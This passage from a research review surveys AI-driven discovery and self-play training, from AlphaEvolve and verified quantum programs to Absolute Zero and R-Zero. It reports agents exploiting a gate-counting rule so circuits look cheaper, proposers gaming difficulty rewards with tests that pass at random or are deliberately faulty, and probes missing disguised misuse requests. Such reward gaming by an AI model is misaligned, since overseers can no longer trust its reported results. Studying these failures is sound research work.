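
The last steps of the pipeline failed in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave only an approximate size, so the researchers couldn't compare it with exact counts. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The four-dimensional construction largely matches one from a published paper after a change of variables. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve that paper, but its language model may have been trained on it.

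Evolutionary search found the patterns here, and other systems and people proved them. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, people also improved the pattern. AlphaEvolve proposed complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing, and the mathematicians got a better bound by replacing them with simpler surfaces and using a probabilistic argument.

### Using known answers as controls

In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fit as many ones as possible into a table of zeros and ones, under the rule that no three rows and three columns may have ones in all nine cells where they cross. They tried 51 table sizes, at about $15 to $30 per size. The best answer was already known for seven of the sizes.

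The search found tables with 116 ones for 11 rows and 21 columns, 121 for 11 by 22, and 132 for 12 by 22. Mathematicians had already proved that tables of these sizes can't hold more, so these counts are the maximum. A computer can quickly check the first table by examining 219,450 combinations of rows and columns.

The results for the other 41 open sizes are lower bounds. Bhan and colleagues point out that many of them may be optimal, but in their own controls the search found the best table for only four of the seven sizes with known answers. If it missed at the same rate on the open sizes, about 19 of the 44 answers would be too low, though seven controls are too few for a firm estimate.

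These were also apparently the first published lower bounds for the open sizes, so the search had no earlier records to beat. Bhan and colleagues describe seven programs, three of which use a standard technique: they repeatedly remove some ones at random and refill the table greedily. A hand-written version might do as well, and running one for the same time would be a valuable comparison.

### A gain that shrank on test data

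Programs that must work on new data are harder to check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input.

The search began with an existing design, the attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all the words in a prompt. It tried about 2,500 alternatives. The error measured during the search fell sharply near the start, but performance on test data improved less.

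The researchers blame much of the early fall on luck. Training a probe starts from random values, and some happen to suit a particular set of examples. The search kept these lucky starts, but their advantage did not carry over to the test data. Training each design from several random starts made the scores less noisy.

A real gain remained. The overall test error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, and the search closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance. The detailed results are more mixed:

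| Test | Attention probe | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Attacks missed when disguised by newly written stories | 43.4% | 27.6% |
| Attacks missed when disguised by known tricks | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.0% | 1.7% |

The evolved probe got worse on known tricks and long harmless prompts, both of which the search's score left out. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search doesn't optimise, which is how to notice such losses before deployment.

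The researchers also designed a probe by hand that was about as good as the evolved one. Its test error was 2.64%, and it beat the evolved probe 51% of the time in resampling tests. Both probes classify a prompt by its most suspicious part, so a long harmless text can't hide a short attack. It is impressive that AlphaEvolve found this idea independently, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer its probe to the researchers' own.

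### Results in use

Google published a list of AlphaEvolve's practical results in May 2026. These are some of the figures that the AlphaEvolve team reported:

| Use | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | A neural network finds workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14% |
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
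| Simulating molecules on a quantum processor | Circuits with a tenth of the previous error |
| Training a large model at Klarna | Twice as fast |
| Planning routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |

Deployment is a demanding test on new cases, because a bad database rule soon costs its owner money. But a list of successes doesn't give the failure rate, and this one gives little information about how well people had tuned the earlier programs. Percentages can also hide the scale of a result. If FM Logistic's figure refers to distance, the routes it covers totalled only about 144,000 km a year.

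AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. This result had a stronger check, because Google DeepMind required verification that the new circuit still worked correctly before using it. AlphaEvolve supplied the improved program or design in all these cases, but Google's list includes no comparison with simpler uses of the same language models.

### Quantum programs with formal proofs

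An evaluator can't score most large quantum programs by running them, because ordinary computers can't simulate them and large enough quantum computers don't exist yet. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, solved this problem by having teams of Gemini 4 agents submit a Lean proof with each program. The proof must show that the program is correct and uses no more resources than the agents state. A separate verifier also checks that the agents haven't altered the problem statement or its definitions.

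In the following results, the cost is the number of quantum bits (*qubits*) multiplied by the number of T gates, a particularly expensive operation:

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing an inverse sine | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| Energy absorbed by fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| A molecule's response to light | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
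| An enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

The agents also reduced the expected number of rounds in a parallel quantum search by up to 2.57 times.

The enzyme comparison was fair because the researchers first applied recently published improvements to the old program, which roughly halved its cost. Using the best published cost, 2.26 × 10¹², would have given a reduction of about five times. The inverse sine had an older baseline, published in 2018, and most of its improvement came before the formal proofs. A search within a restricted class of circuits, which ordinary computers can test in seconds, had already reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10⁵. The stage with Lean proofs cut it by a further 11%.

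Even with formal proofs, some agents exploited the way a specification counted one type of gate. This made circuits appear to need fewer resources without improving them, and the specification had to be changed. The improved programs are also still far too large for early error-corrected quantum computers, which are projected to run about a million operations. The fusion program needs 4,338 qubits and about 10¹¹ T gates per run.

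The system built by Shirobokov and colleagues used evolutionary search only in a loose form. They contrast it with single search loops such as AlphaEvolve, and they left each team's design open. The system still had selection and inheritance, because a shared wiki stored the best verified program for each problem and new teams could start from that program. Teams also exchanged unproven ideas at scheduled online conferences.

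On the three scientific tasks, an average of 61% of the cost reduction came from ideas within a team, 15% from other teams' wiki entries or proofs, and 24% from conferences. These shares cover the period when both channels were active. They show where ideas began, but not how far one team would have got with the whole budget.

### Separating discovery from recall

A model that solves a published problem may be remembering or looking up the answer. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, measured how much this matters. They wrote Lean statements for 110 mathematical problems solved in 2026 and 90 still open. They tested seven AI agents on 50 of them, 40 already solved and 10 still open, and accepted only proofs that passed two independent checkers.

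Without access to the literature, the agents solved between zero and seven of the 40 problems. With live web access, they solved up to 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. A proof passes the same checks whether an agent discovered it or retrieved it, so to tell which happened, researchers have to control what the agents can read.

An evaluation also has to control for what the model may have learned in training. For 55 of the 110 solved problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. A later model from the same family might know the answer even without web access, so Yao and colleagues exclude such problems when testing that model. The low scores without web access may understate what the agents can do, because the agents often gave up before their time ran out.

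Using unsolved problems avoids most of this difficulty. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 problems, most of them unsolved, whose answers a program can check. Some require an object that beats a published record, and others require an object that nobody has found. The largest group requires an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal.

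The formula checker requires agreement to 20 digits where that many are available, but the prompt gives the model at most five. This makes it harder for the model to invent a formula that merely fits the digits it was given. If a model tried a million unrelated formulas with values spread over a similar range, about ten might agree to five digits by chance, but almost certainly none would agree to 20. A 20-digit match is therefore very strong evidence that a formula is correct, but not a proof.

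GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced three new results on this benchmark. The models received a problem and returned a finished answer, without an evolutionary archive. Researchers built FunSearch and AlphaEvolve for tasks like beating published records, so it would be useful to compare these results with those of an evolutionary system run on the same problems at equal cost.

### What direct reasoning can now do

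Some of the strongest AI results of 2026 are proofs that cover every size of a problem. One example concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. The standard method takes about $N \log N$ steps for $N$ samples. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that if each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ steps are enough and no method can do substantially better.

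Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that Lean proofs cover both halves of the result. Within a day, an outside blogger had rebuilt the proofs and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. The checker also rejected a version of the statement that the blogger had deliberately made false.

Evolving programs could at most have suggested the first half of this result, because a fast program shows only that one method works on the sizes tested. The second half rules out every possible method. The same is true of OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications gives an exponent of about 2.79 when applied repeatedly. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) has since set out a method that achieves 9/4.

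It is not clear whether OpenAI used an evolutionary archive for these two results. Maier explains the Fourier proof and how it was checked, but not how the model found it. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, discusses a related OpenAI result but refers only to an unnamed model.

The evidence is better for an earlier result. Erdős had asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an OpenAI model found an arrangement with more such pairs than the one mathematicians had long thought close to optimal. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians checked and shortened the proof. One was Bloom, who had rejected the claim about ten Erdős problems. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. It suggests that the model reached the result by direct reasoning, but because it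 is abridged, it can't rule out many earlier attempts.

OpenAI has also released the prompt behind one of its proofs. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". Such a prompt is a much simpler aid than an archive of scored programs, and its emphasis on effort fits Yao and colleagues' finding that agents tend to give up early.

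Finding a new mathematical construction therefore no longer requires evolutionary search, even when the construction is the goal. Evolutionary search has its clearest advantage where measurement is the only way to compare programs. For example, OpenAI's theorem doesn't show how to speed up a Fourier transform on a particular chip. For a million samples, it allows at most a four- or fivefold saving before accounting for unknown constants, and it doesn't include the time spent moving data. An evolutionary search can time real programs on the chip.

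The method also suits problems about irregular objects of a fixed size, such as packing 26 circles, where there may be no neat argument to find. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians in the 67-problem study, also uses tools like AlphaEvolve before attempting a proof, to look quickly for counterexamples to a possible inequality. This can save him from trying to prove something false.

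## Building problems by self-play

In the searches described so far, a person chose the problem. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model entirely on problems it wrote itself. The problems are about short Python programs, so the system can get the right answers by running code.

### One round of Absolute Zero

A single model plays both proposer and solver. A round has four steps:

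1. The proposer reads a few earlier problems, with an instruction to write something different, and writes a program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects the proposal if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output is fixed and the problem goes into a store.
3. The solver attempts the problem, and Python checks its answers. Several attempts give an estimate of the solve rate.
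4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. The solver earns rewards for right answers, and the proposer for problems of a useful difficulty.

The store starts with a single program, which returns its input unchanged. The test for randomness takes little compute but is weak, since a program that returns a fair coin flip would pass it half the time.

Suppose the proposer writes this program, with "banana" as the input:

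```
def f(word):
    return len(set(word))
```

The program counts the different letters in a word, so Python returns 3. The system can turn a program like this into three types of task:

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and "banana" | The output, 3 |
| Abduction | The program and the output 3 | Any input that gives 3, such as "cat" |
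| Induction | Some inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program that also works on hidden inputs |

For induction, the proposer takes a stored program and writes more inputs and a description. Some inputs are hidden from the solver so that it cannot just list the answers it has seen, as models did in the train puzzles. Training on deduction alone gave an average score of 43.3 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.8 for training on all three types.

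### Rewarding a useful difficulty

If $s$ is the solve rate, the proposer in Absolute Zero earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two separate models, a proposer and a solver, from the same starting model. The proposer writes mathematics questions in words, so there is no program to run. The solver's most common answer serves as a pseudo-label. If $p$ is the share of attempts that agree with it, the proposer earns

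$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch.

If two of eight attempts succeed, Absolute Zero's reward is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and R-Zero's is $1 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. Two other systems use simpler rules. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, give the proposer 1 if some of the attempts agree but not all, and 0 otherwise. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, start from a zero-sum rule, in which the proposer's reward is minus the solver's average score. The four rules compare as follows, if a success scores 1 and a failure 0:

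| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the R-Zero and Self-Questioning columns, an answer counts as a success if it matches the solver's most common answer, so there is always at least one success. If the solver gives the right answer twice and the same wrong answer six times, R-Zero treats the wrong one as correct. Such errors become more common as the questions get harder.

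The first three rules give no reward for a problem that the solver always gets right, because the solver would learn little from it. R-Zero trains its solver with GRPO, which compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so a right answer counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25 (before rescaling). If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. R-Zero therefore trains the solver only on questions for which three to seven of ten answers agree.

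Absolute Zero compares each attempt's reward with the average over all problems of the same type, so problems that the solver always solves or always fails can still change the weights. But the solved problems only reinforce what the solver already does, and the failed ones provide no correct attempt to reinforce.

Absolute Zero's formula seems to favour the hardest problems that the solver can just manage, but with few attempts these often look impossible. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of success, the expected reward from $n$ attempts is

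$$(1-q) - (1-q)^n.$$

With eight attempts, the average reward for a problem with a one in eight chance of being solved on each attempt is 0.53, because all eight attempts fail about a third of the time. The average reward is highest, at 0.65, when that chance, $q$, is about 0.26.

### Zero-sum rewards and other ways to go wrong

Under the zero-sum rule, the best problem for the proposer is one that the solver always fails. Zero-sum rewards work in chess because a player can only win by playing better within the rules, but a proposer can win more easily by asking a bad question.

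Kuba and colleagues applied the rule to general instructions, with a separate reward model scoring the answers. In some experiments, the game degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that was unhelpful. The researchers then had a copy of the starting model rate each request and answer out of seven, with points for a clear request and a useful answer, and added the rating to both roles' rewards. The game was no longer zero-sum, and they found that training could continue more or less indefinitely. But a good rating does not guarantee a sensible request. After 1,000 iterations, the proposer asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

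A proposer can also exploit rewards for medium difficulty. It could write a program that scrambles its input through a long chain of arithmetic and returns one of four values. A solver could guess and be right a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the solve rate that Absolute Zero rewards most, but it would learn nothing. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, describe a similar trick for software, in which the proposer writes a test that passes at random. They also point out that a proposer could keep the solve rate on target by setting longer and longer multiplications, and the solver would then practise nothing else.

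*CompassPlay* (2026) addresses this by computing how training on a problem would change the solver's weights and comparing that change with the one from a fixed set of reference problems. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two changes point in the same direction. This measures a problem's usefulness more directly than the solve rate does, but in coding it requires outside problems with known solutions, so the system no longer starts from zero data.

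### Where the right answer comes from

Running a program gives a definite answer, but only to questions about what programs do. Other systems extend self-play to a wider range of problems, and each has a different weakness.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, introduced OPT-Zero, a self-play method for learning to express practical decisions as mathematics. The proposer writes a word problem, a mathematical model of it, and code to solve the model. Optimisation software such as Gurobi then finds the best possible value. The solver sees only the word problem, and its answer must be within about 1% of that value.

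For example, a bakery might earn £3 on each loaf and £2 on each cake, with room for four items and at most three loaves. The best plan is three loaves and one cake, for £11. If the proposer left the limit on loaves out of the story, the right answer would be £12, and the system would mark that answer wrong. The software guarantees that the answer is correct for the mathematical model, but not that the story matches the model.

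In Self-Questioning Language Models, the proposer writes a programming problem and five unit tests, which check a program's behaviour on particular inputs. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if the solver's program passes some of the tests but not all. This gives it an incentive to write faulty tests, because if one of the five is wrong, a correct program passes only the other four and the proposer gets the full reward.

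Self-play SWE-RL is better protected because its problems come from working software. The steps are:

1. The proposer explores a real code repository, works out how to run its tests, and inserts a bug, for example by deleting code from several files.
2. It also weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug.
3. The system checks that the chosen tests pass on the original code and that enough of them fail with the bug. It then restores each changed file on its own, and rejects the bug if restoring any one of them fixes no test.
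4. The solver sees the broken code and the tests that the proposer removed, and tries to repair the code. The system deletes the version history first, so the solver can't look up the original.
5. The system restores the original test files and runs them on the repaired code.

Every problem has a solution, because the original code passes the tests. A failed repair can also become a new bug for the solver to fix, which adds the kinds of mistakes programmers make while working.

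A proof checker can verify a proof of any formal statement. Minimo, a 2024 system, trains one agent to propose conjectures and another to prove them. STP, from 2025, similarly uses a language model to state and prove theorems in a formal language. A proof that passes the checker is correct whoever wrote the conjecture, so neither system needs problems with known answers. But when a conjecture has not been proved, the checker can't show whether it is false or just hard to prove. It also accepts proofs of pointless statements, such as any claim about a number assumed to be both even and odd.

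### How much the models improve

These are the main results on tests that the systems did not train on:

| System | Starting model | Test | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of coding and mathematics | 39.8 to 46.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | The same | 40.2 to 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1-8B | The same | 16.0 to 19.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven mathematics benchmarks | 42.6 to 49.9 |
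| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | The same | 48.6 to 53.7 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker-8B | The same | 36.4 to 38.5 |
| Self-Questioning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 to 94.8 |
| Self-Questioning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Linear equations | 44.0 to 60.0 |
| Self-Questioning | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | Codeforces programming problems | 32.0 to 39.1 |
| Language Self-Play | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Win rate against the starting model | 33.3 to 40.6 |
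| Self-play SWE-RL | CWM-sft, 32B | SWE-bench Verified | Up 10.4 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | CWM-sft, 32B | SWE-Bench Pro | Up 7.8 |

(In Language Self-Play, the starting model wins, ties and loses against itself equally often, so its win rate is a third.)

None of the systems trained on human-written problems or answers, although Self-play SWE-RL needs real repositories and Language Self-Play needs a reward model. The figures are slightly uncertain because they can differ even within a paper. Huang and colleagues report a 6.5-point gain for the 4-billion-parameter model in their summary, but their main table implies 7.4 points.

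Llama models and their descendants gained much less than Qwen models. Size had no consistent effect. With Absolute Zero, coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, but with R-Zero the larger Qwen model gained less than the smaller one. These results may not carry over to the best models of late 2026, which are far stronger than all of the models tested.

OPT-Zero, from September 2026, is among the newest systems. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 81.6% on six optimisation benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Its solver trained on only 64 problems in each of 15 rounds. Other recent work mostly modifies R-Zero's design. For instance, *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role, and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's reward but uses a diagnosis of the model to guide what the proposer writes.

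Training the proposer does not always make much difference:

| System | Score with an untrained proposer | Score with a trained proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OPT-Zero | 75.1 | 81.6 |

In Absolute Zero, showing the proposer earlier problems mattered more than training it. Without them, the average fell to 43.8. Wei and colleagues found that rewarding the proposer according to the solve rate, with a rescaled version of Absolute Zero's reward, was barely better than only checking that a bug was valid. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard. The proposer's instructions had a clearer effect. When it was only asked for a bug, it tended to change a single line, such as `var = 0` to `var = 1`, and the solver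 learned less than it did from bugs that removed large pieces of code.

OPT-Zero's larger gain fits this explanation, because its proposer gets more detailed feedback. The reward is zero for an invalid problem, low if the proposer's own code gets the wrong answer, and otherwise depends on features such as how many limits share the same variables. But OPT-Zero's proposer also practises writing models and code, which the benchmarks test, and it shares its weights with the solver, so part of the gain may come from this practice rather than from better problems. R-Zero keeps the proposer and solver separate, so its gain of nearly five points on the smaller model is better evidence that a trained proposer writes more useful problems.

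### Comparison with human-written problems

Zhao and colleagues' best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, but the two had different starting models. Absolute Zero scored 46.8 when it started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the same model and trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. When both started from the coding version, Absolute Zero scored 50.4 and the best model trained on curated problems scored 44.3. The researchers didn't equalise the amount of training, so neither comparison establishes whether self-generated or curated problems are better for training.

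Training on R-Zero's problems works about as well as training on human-written ones. A table in Huang and colleagues' paper gives the 4-billion-parameter model an average mathematics score of 50.6 after training on human-labelled problems and 49.9 after R-Zero, while a figure gives 49.0 for human-labelled problems and 49.1 for R-Zero. Both methods used the same training settings, but R-Zero also has to train a proposer, and in each round the solver answers 8,000 candidate questions ten times each before its own training starts. At equal compute, R-Zero would probably score lower.

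Language Self-Play also performed about as well as training on an existing dataset, with a win rate of 40.6% compared with 40.9% for reinforcement learning on Alpaca. However, an OpenAI model generated Alpaca's instructions from a small set of human-written examples, so this result does not compare self-play with training on human-written problems. OPT-Zero averaged 81.6%, below the 83.9% of StepORLM, which trained on 50,000 examples written with the help of experts and GPT-4o. When each question has equal weight, their averages are almost equal, at 90.3% for OPT-Zero and 90.4% for StepORLM.

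Wei and colleagues came closest to an equal-compute test. They trained the same starting model on the same repositories for 150 steps, or about 2.5 billion tokens, with either self-play or human-written issue descriptions and tests. Self-play was ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. This is the best evidence that self-generated problems can be better than human ones, but it comes from one model in one field. The benchmark scores have a standard error of about two points, so the gap between the two methods is less certain than the gain over the starting model. The token count also excludes the compute needed to run the test suite on every proposed bug.

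Combining self-generated problems with human data seems to work better than using either alone. Training on human data after R-Zero raised the score by up to 2.4 points for the smaller model and 3.7 for the larger, compared with human data alone. These gains are from the best of three checkpoints, and at the last one the smaller model gained only 0.6 points. The combined models also had more training in total, which may explain some of the gain.

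### Whether training adds anything new

A common objection is that this training only brings out what the starting model already knew. If the model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and no other answer more than 20%, rewarding the most common answer can make it give the right one nearly always. Its score would rise a lot without any new information entering the system.

Several results support the objection. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* mentions evidence that Qwen models improve even when their rewards are spurious, so a gain on a Qwen model doesn't prove that it learned anything from the problems. Wingard's team also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on one narrow type of problem, involving arithmetic modulo a prime, and accuracy rose by about ten points. This experiment doesn't help much with the question, because the model struggled to format its answers and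 the team did not have time to test a model from another family.

Self-Questioning Language Models includes a more informative control, which repeats self-play with a reward for the format of the answer. This gave 11 of the 16 points gained by full self-play on linear equations, but only 3.5 of 16 on multiplication. Much of the gain on linear equations therefore seems to come from formatting answers properly, but most of the gain on multiplication does not.

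Qwen's developers made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the same starting model as Absolute Zero, but through ordinary further training. It averages 46.7 on Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks, and Absolute Zero averages 46.8. Self-play may therefore have brought out abilities that other kinds of training also bring out.

However, the choice of problems affects the result even when the starting model is the same. In Absolute Zero, training on all three task types scored 3.5 points higher than training on deduction alone, which would be hard to explain if any reward worked equally well. In Self-play SWE-RL, a solver that kept receiving new bugs improved more than one trained on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier runs. These results show that good problems matter, but possibly because they bring out existing abilities more effectively.

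A better test would give the starting model many attempts at each problem. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the starting model can eventually solve everything that the trained model solves, training has made it more reliable without enabling it to solve new problems. The main results for Absolute Zero, OPT-Zero and Self-play SWE-RL come from a single attempt per problem, so they can't show whether training did more than improve reliability. Greater reliability is still valuable, since it spares users from running a coding agent 256 times and searching through the results.

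The objection is stronger for facts than for skills. AlphaZero needed only the rules of chess, because everything about good play follows from them. Similarly, a model could get much better at multiplication by practicing and checking its answers. But Wei and colleagues consider a person who has only a Python interpreter. That person could master Python but could not discover what real software projects contain, because the rules of the language don't determine it. They therefore base their problems on real repositories, which supply new information but make the method depend on code that people wrote.

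## Keeping self-generated problems correct, varied and learnable

A self-play run can improve a model for a few rounds and then undo the improvement, because the problems change along with the proposer and the solver. More of the problems may come with wrong answers. The solver's attempts may disagree because a question is ambiguous, not because it is hard. For example, "How many months have 28 days?" has two defensible answers, 1 and 12. The proposer may reword old problems, or it may write problems so hard that the solver produces hardly any correct attempts to learn from. Only this last failure necessarily lowers the measured solve rate, so a system can hit its target rate while its problems get worse.

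### When a common mistake wins the vote

R-Zero rewards its proposer most for questions to which half of the solver's attempts give the same answer. Huang and colleagues have a good reason for this target. If a share $p$ of attempts is correct, the variance of the solver's rewards is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at one half, and a higher variance guarantees that the solver has more left to learn. But this argument relies on the share of attempts that are correct, and R-Zero measures only the share that agree.

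Suppose the question is: "A car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?" If the town is 60 km away, the car covers 120 km in three hours, so the answer is 40 km/h. A common mistake is to average the two speeds and answer 45. The table shows how training would treat ten attempts, before any rescaling:

| Answer | Attempts | Training signal with the vote | Training signal with the right answer |
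|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 40 | 4 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| 50 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The vote makes 45 the pseudo-label, the proposer gets the highest possible reward for difficulty, and training makes the mistake more common. If seven of ten attempts give 45 in the next round, the question still passes R-Zero's filter. More votes wouldn't help, because if the solver answers 45 half the time and 40 only 40% of the time, a vote of 1,000 attempts will almost always choose 45.

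A higher target is safer because it leaves fewer attempts that could hold a better answer. Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, tested this with a self-play system that also uses majority votes. Its proposer earns credit for difficulty only if the solve rate is between a floor and 0.9, and earns most halfway between them. The researchers tried three floors and compared the pseudo-labels of 300 problems from each version with GPT-5's most common answer:

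| Floor | Target solve rate | Labels that match GPT-5 | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 70.8% | 29.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 52.3% | 27.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 42.3% | 26.0 |

The starting model scored 25.6, so a target of one half removed nearly all of the gain. The comparison doesn't show how many mismatches came from faulty problems and how many from wrong answers to good ones.

### R-Zero round by round

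Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's pseudo-labels against the answers of two stronger models. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Round | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Labels correct, according to Gemini | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two checkers give different levels, but both show a steady fall. The questions also got harder, as intended. The first-round solver correctly answered 59% of the first-round questions and 47% of the third-round questions.

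In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to its starting score of 42.6. The 8-billion-parameter model also declined but kept about four points of its gain. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round.

Performance began to decline at different label accuracies in different models. The smallest model started to get worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Wrong labels may still be the cause, since larger models may tolerate more errors, but the difference suggests looking for other causes too. Repetition is a strong candidate. Removing R-Zero's penalty for similar questions lowered mathematics performance by 3.3 points, compared with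 1.7 for removing the filter on agreement.

Pseudo-labels can become more accurate during training, as they did over three rounds in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026). That system labels problems from an existing collection, so its labels improve as its solver does. R-Zero's proposer instead keeps moving to questions that the current solver answers inconsistently, which can cancel the benefit of a better solver.

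Gains last for more rounds in some systems than in others. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents, found little or no benefit from later rounds, but the models trained in *MM-Zero* (2026), which process images and text, were still improving in the fifth round.

### The same problem in new words

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch. The proposer can therefore avoid the penalty by reusing a question from an earlier round, or by keeping the method and changing the story. For example, one question might describe chickens and rabbits with 20 heads and 56 legs in total, and another might describe motorcycles and cars with 56 wheels across 20 vehicles. The questions share few words, but both require solving $x + y = 20$ and $2x + 4y = 56$.

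In R-Zero, the share of repeated questions rose from 71% to 84% over the run, even as the system's own repetition penalty fell. Li and colleagues call this a *diversity illusion*. They measured it by finding the three stored questions most similar to each new one and using GPT-4o to check whether the new question was equivalent to any of them.

Their repair, R-Diverse, has four steps:

1. A code model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, with names such as "rabbits" replaced by variables.
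2. As in *ShinkaEvolve*, an embedding model measures how similar the program is to stored ones, here from all earlier rounds.
3. The proposer loses reward if the new program is too similar to the stored ones.
4. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that it doesn't forget earlier skills.

If $m$ is the highest similarity to any stored program and $a$ is the average similarity to all of them, the penalty is

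$$\tfrac12\max(0,\, m - 0.5) + \tfrac12\max(0,\, a - 0.25).$$

The first term discourages copies, and the second discourages questions from a region the proposer has already covered heavily. With $m = 0.9$ and $a = 0.35$, the penalty is 0.25, which is half the maximum difficulty reward in this system.

R-Diverse improved in every round. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. It scored only 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. The questions still became harder, as shown by the first-round solver's success rate, which fell from 55% on the first set to 41% on the fifth.

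This is good evidence that repetition caused much of R-Zero's decline, but R-Diverse only partly fixes the problem. GPT-4o still classified 53% of R-Diverse's last questions as repeats, down from 59% at the start. R-Diverse also still labels questions by majority vote, so a common mistake can become the label. Comparing programs is also of little use for tasks such as writing a letter.

### New concepts or outside documents

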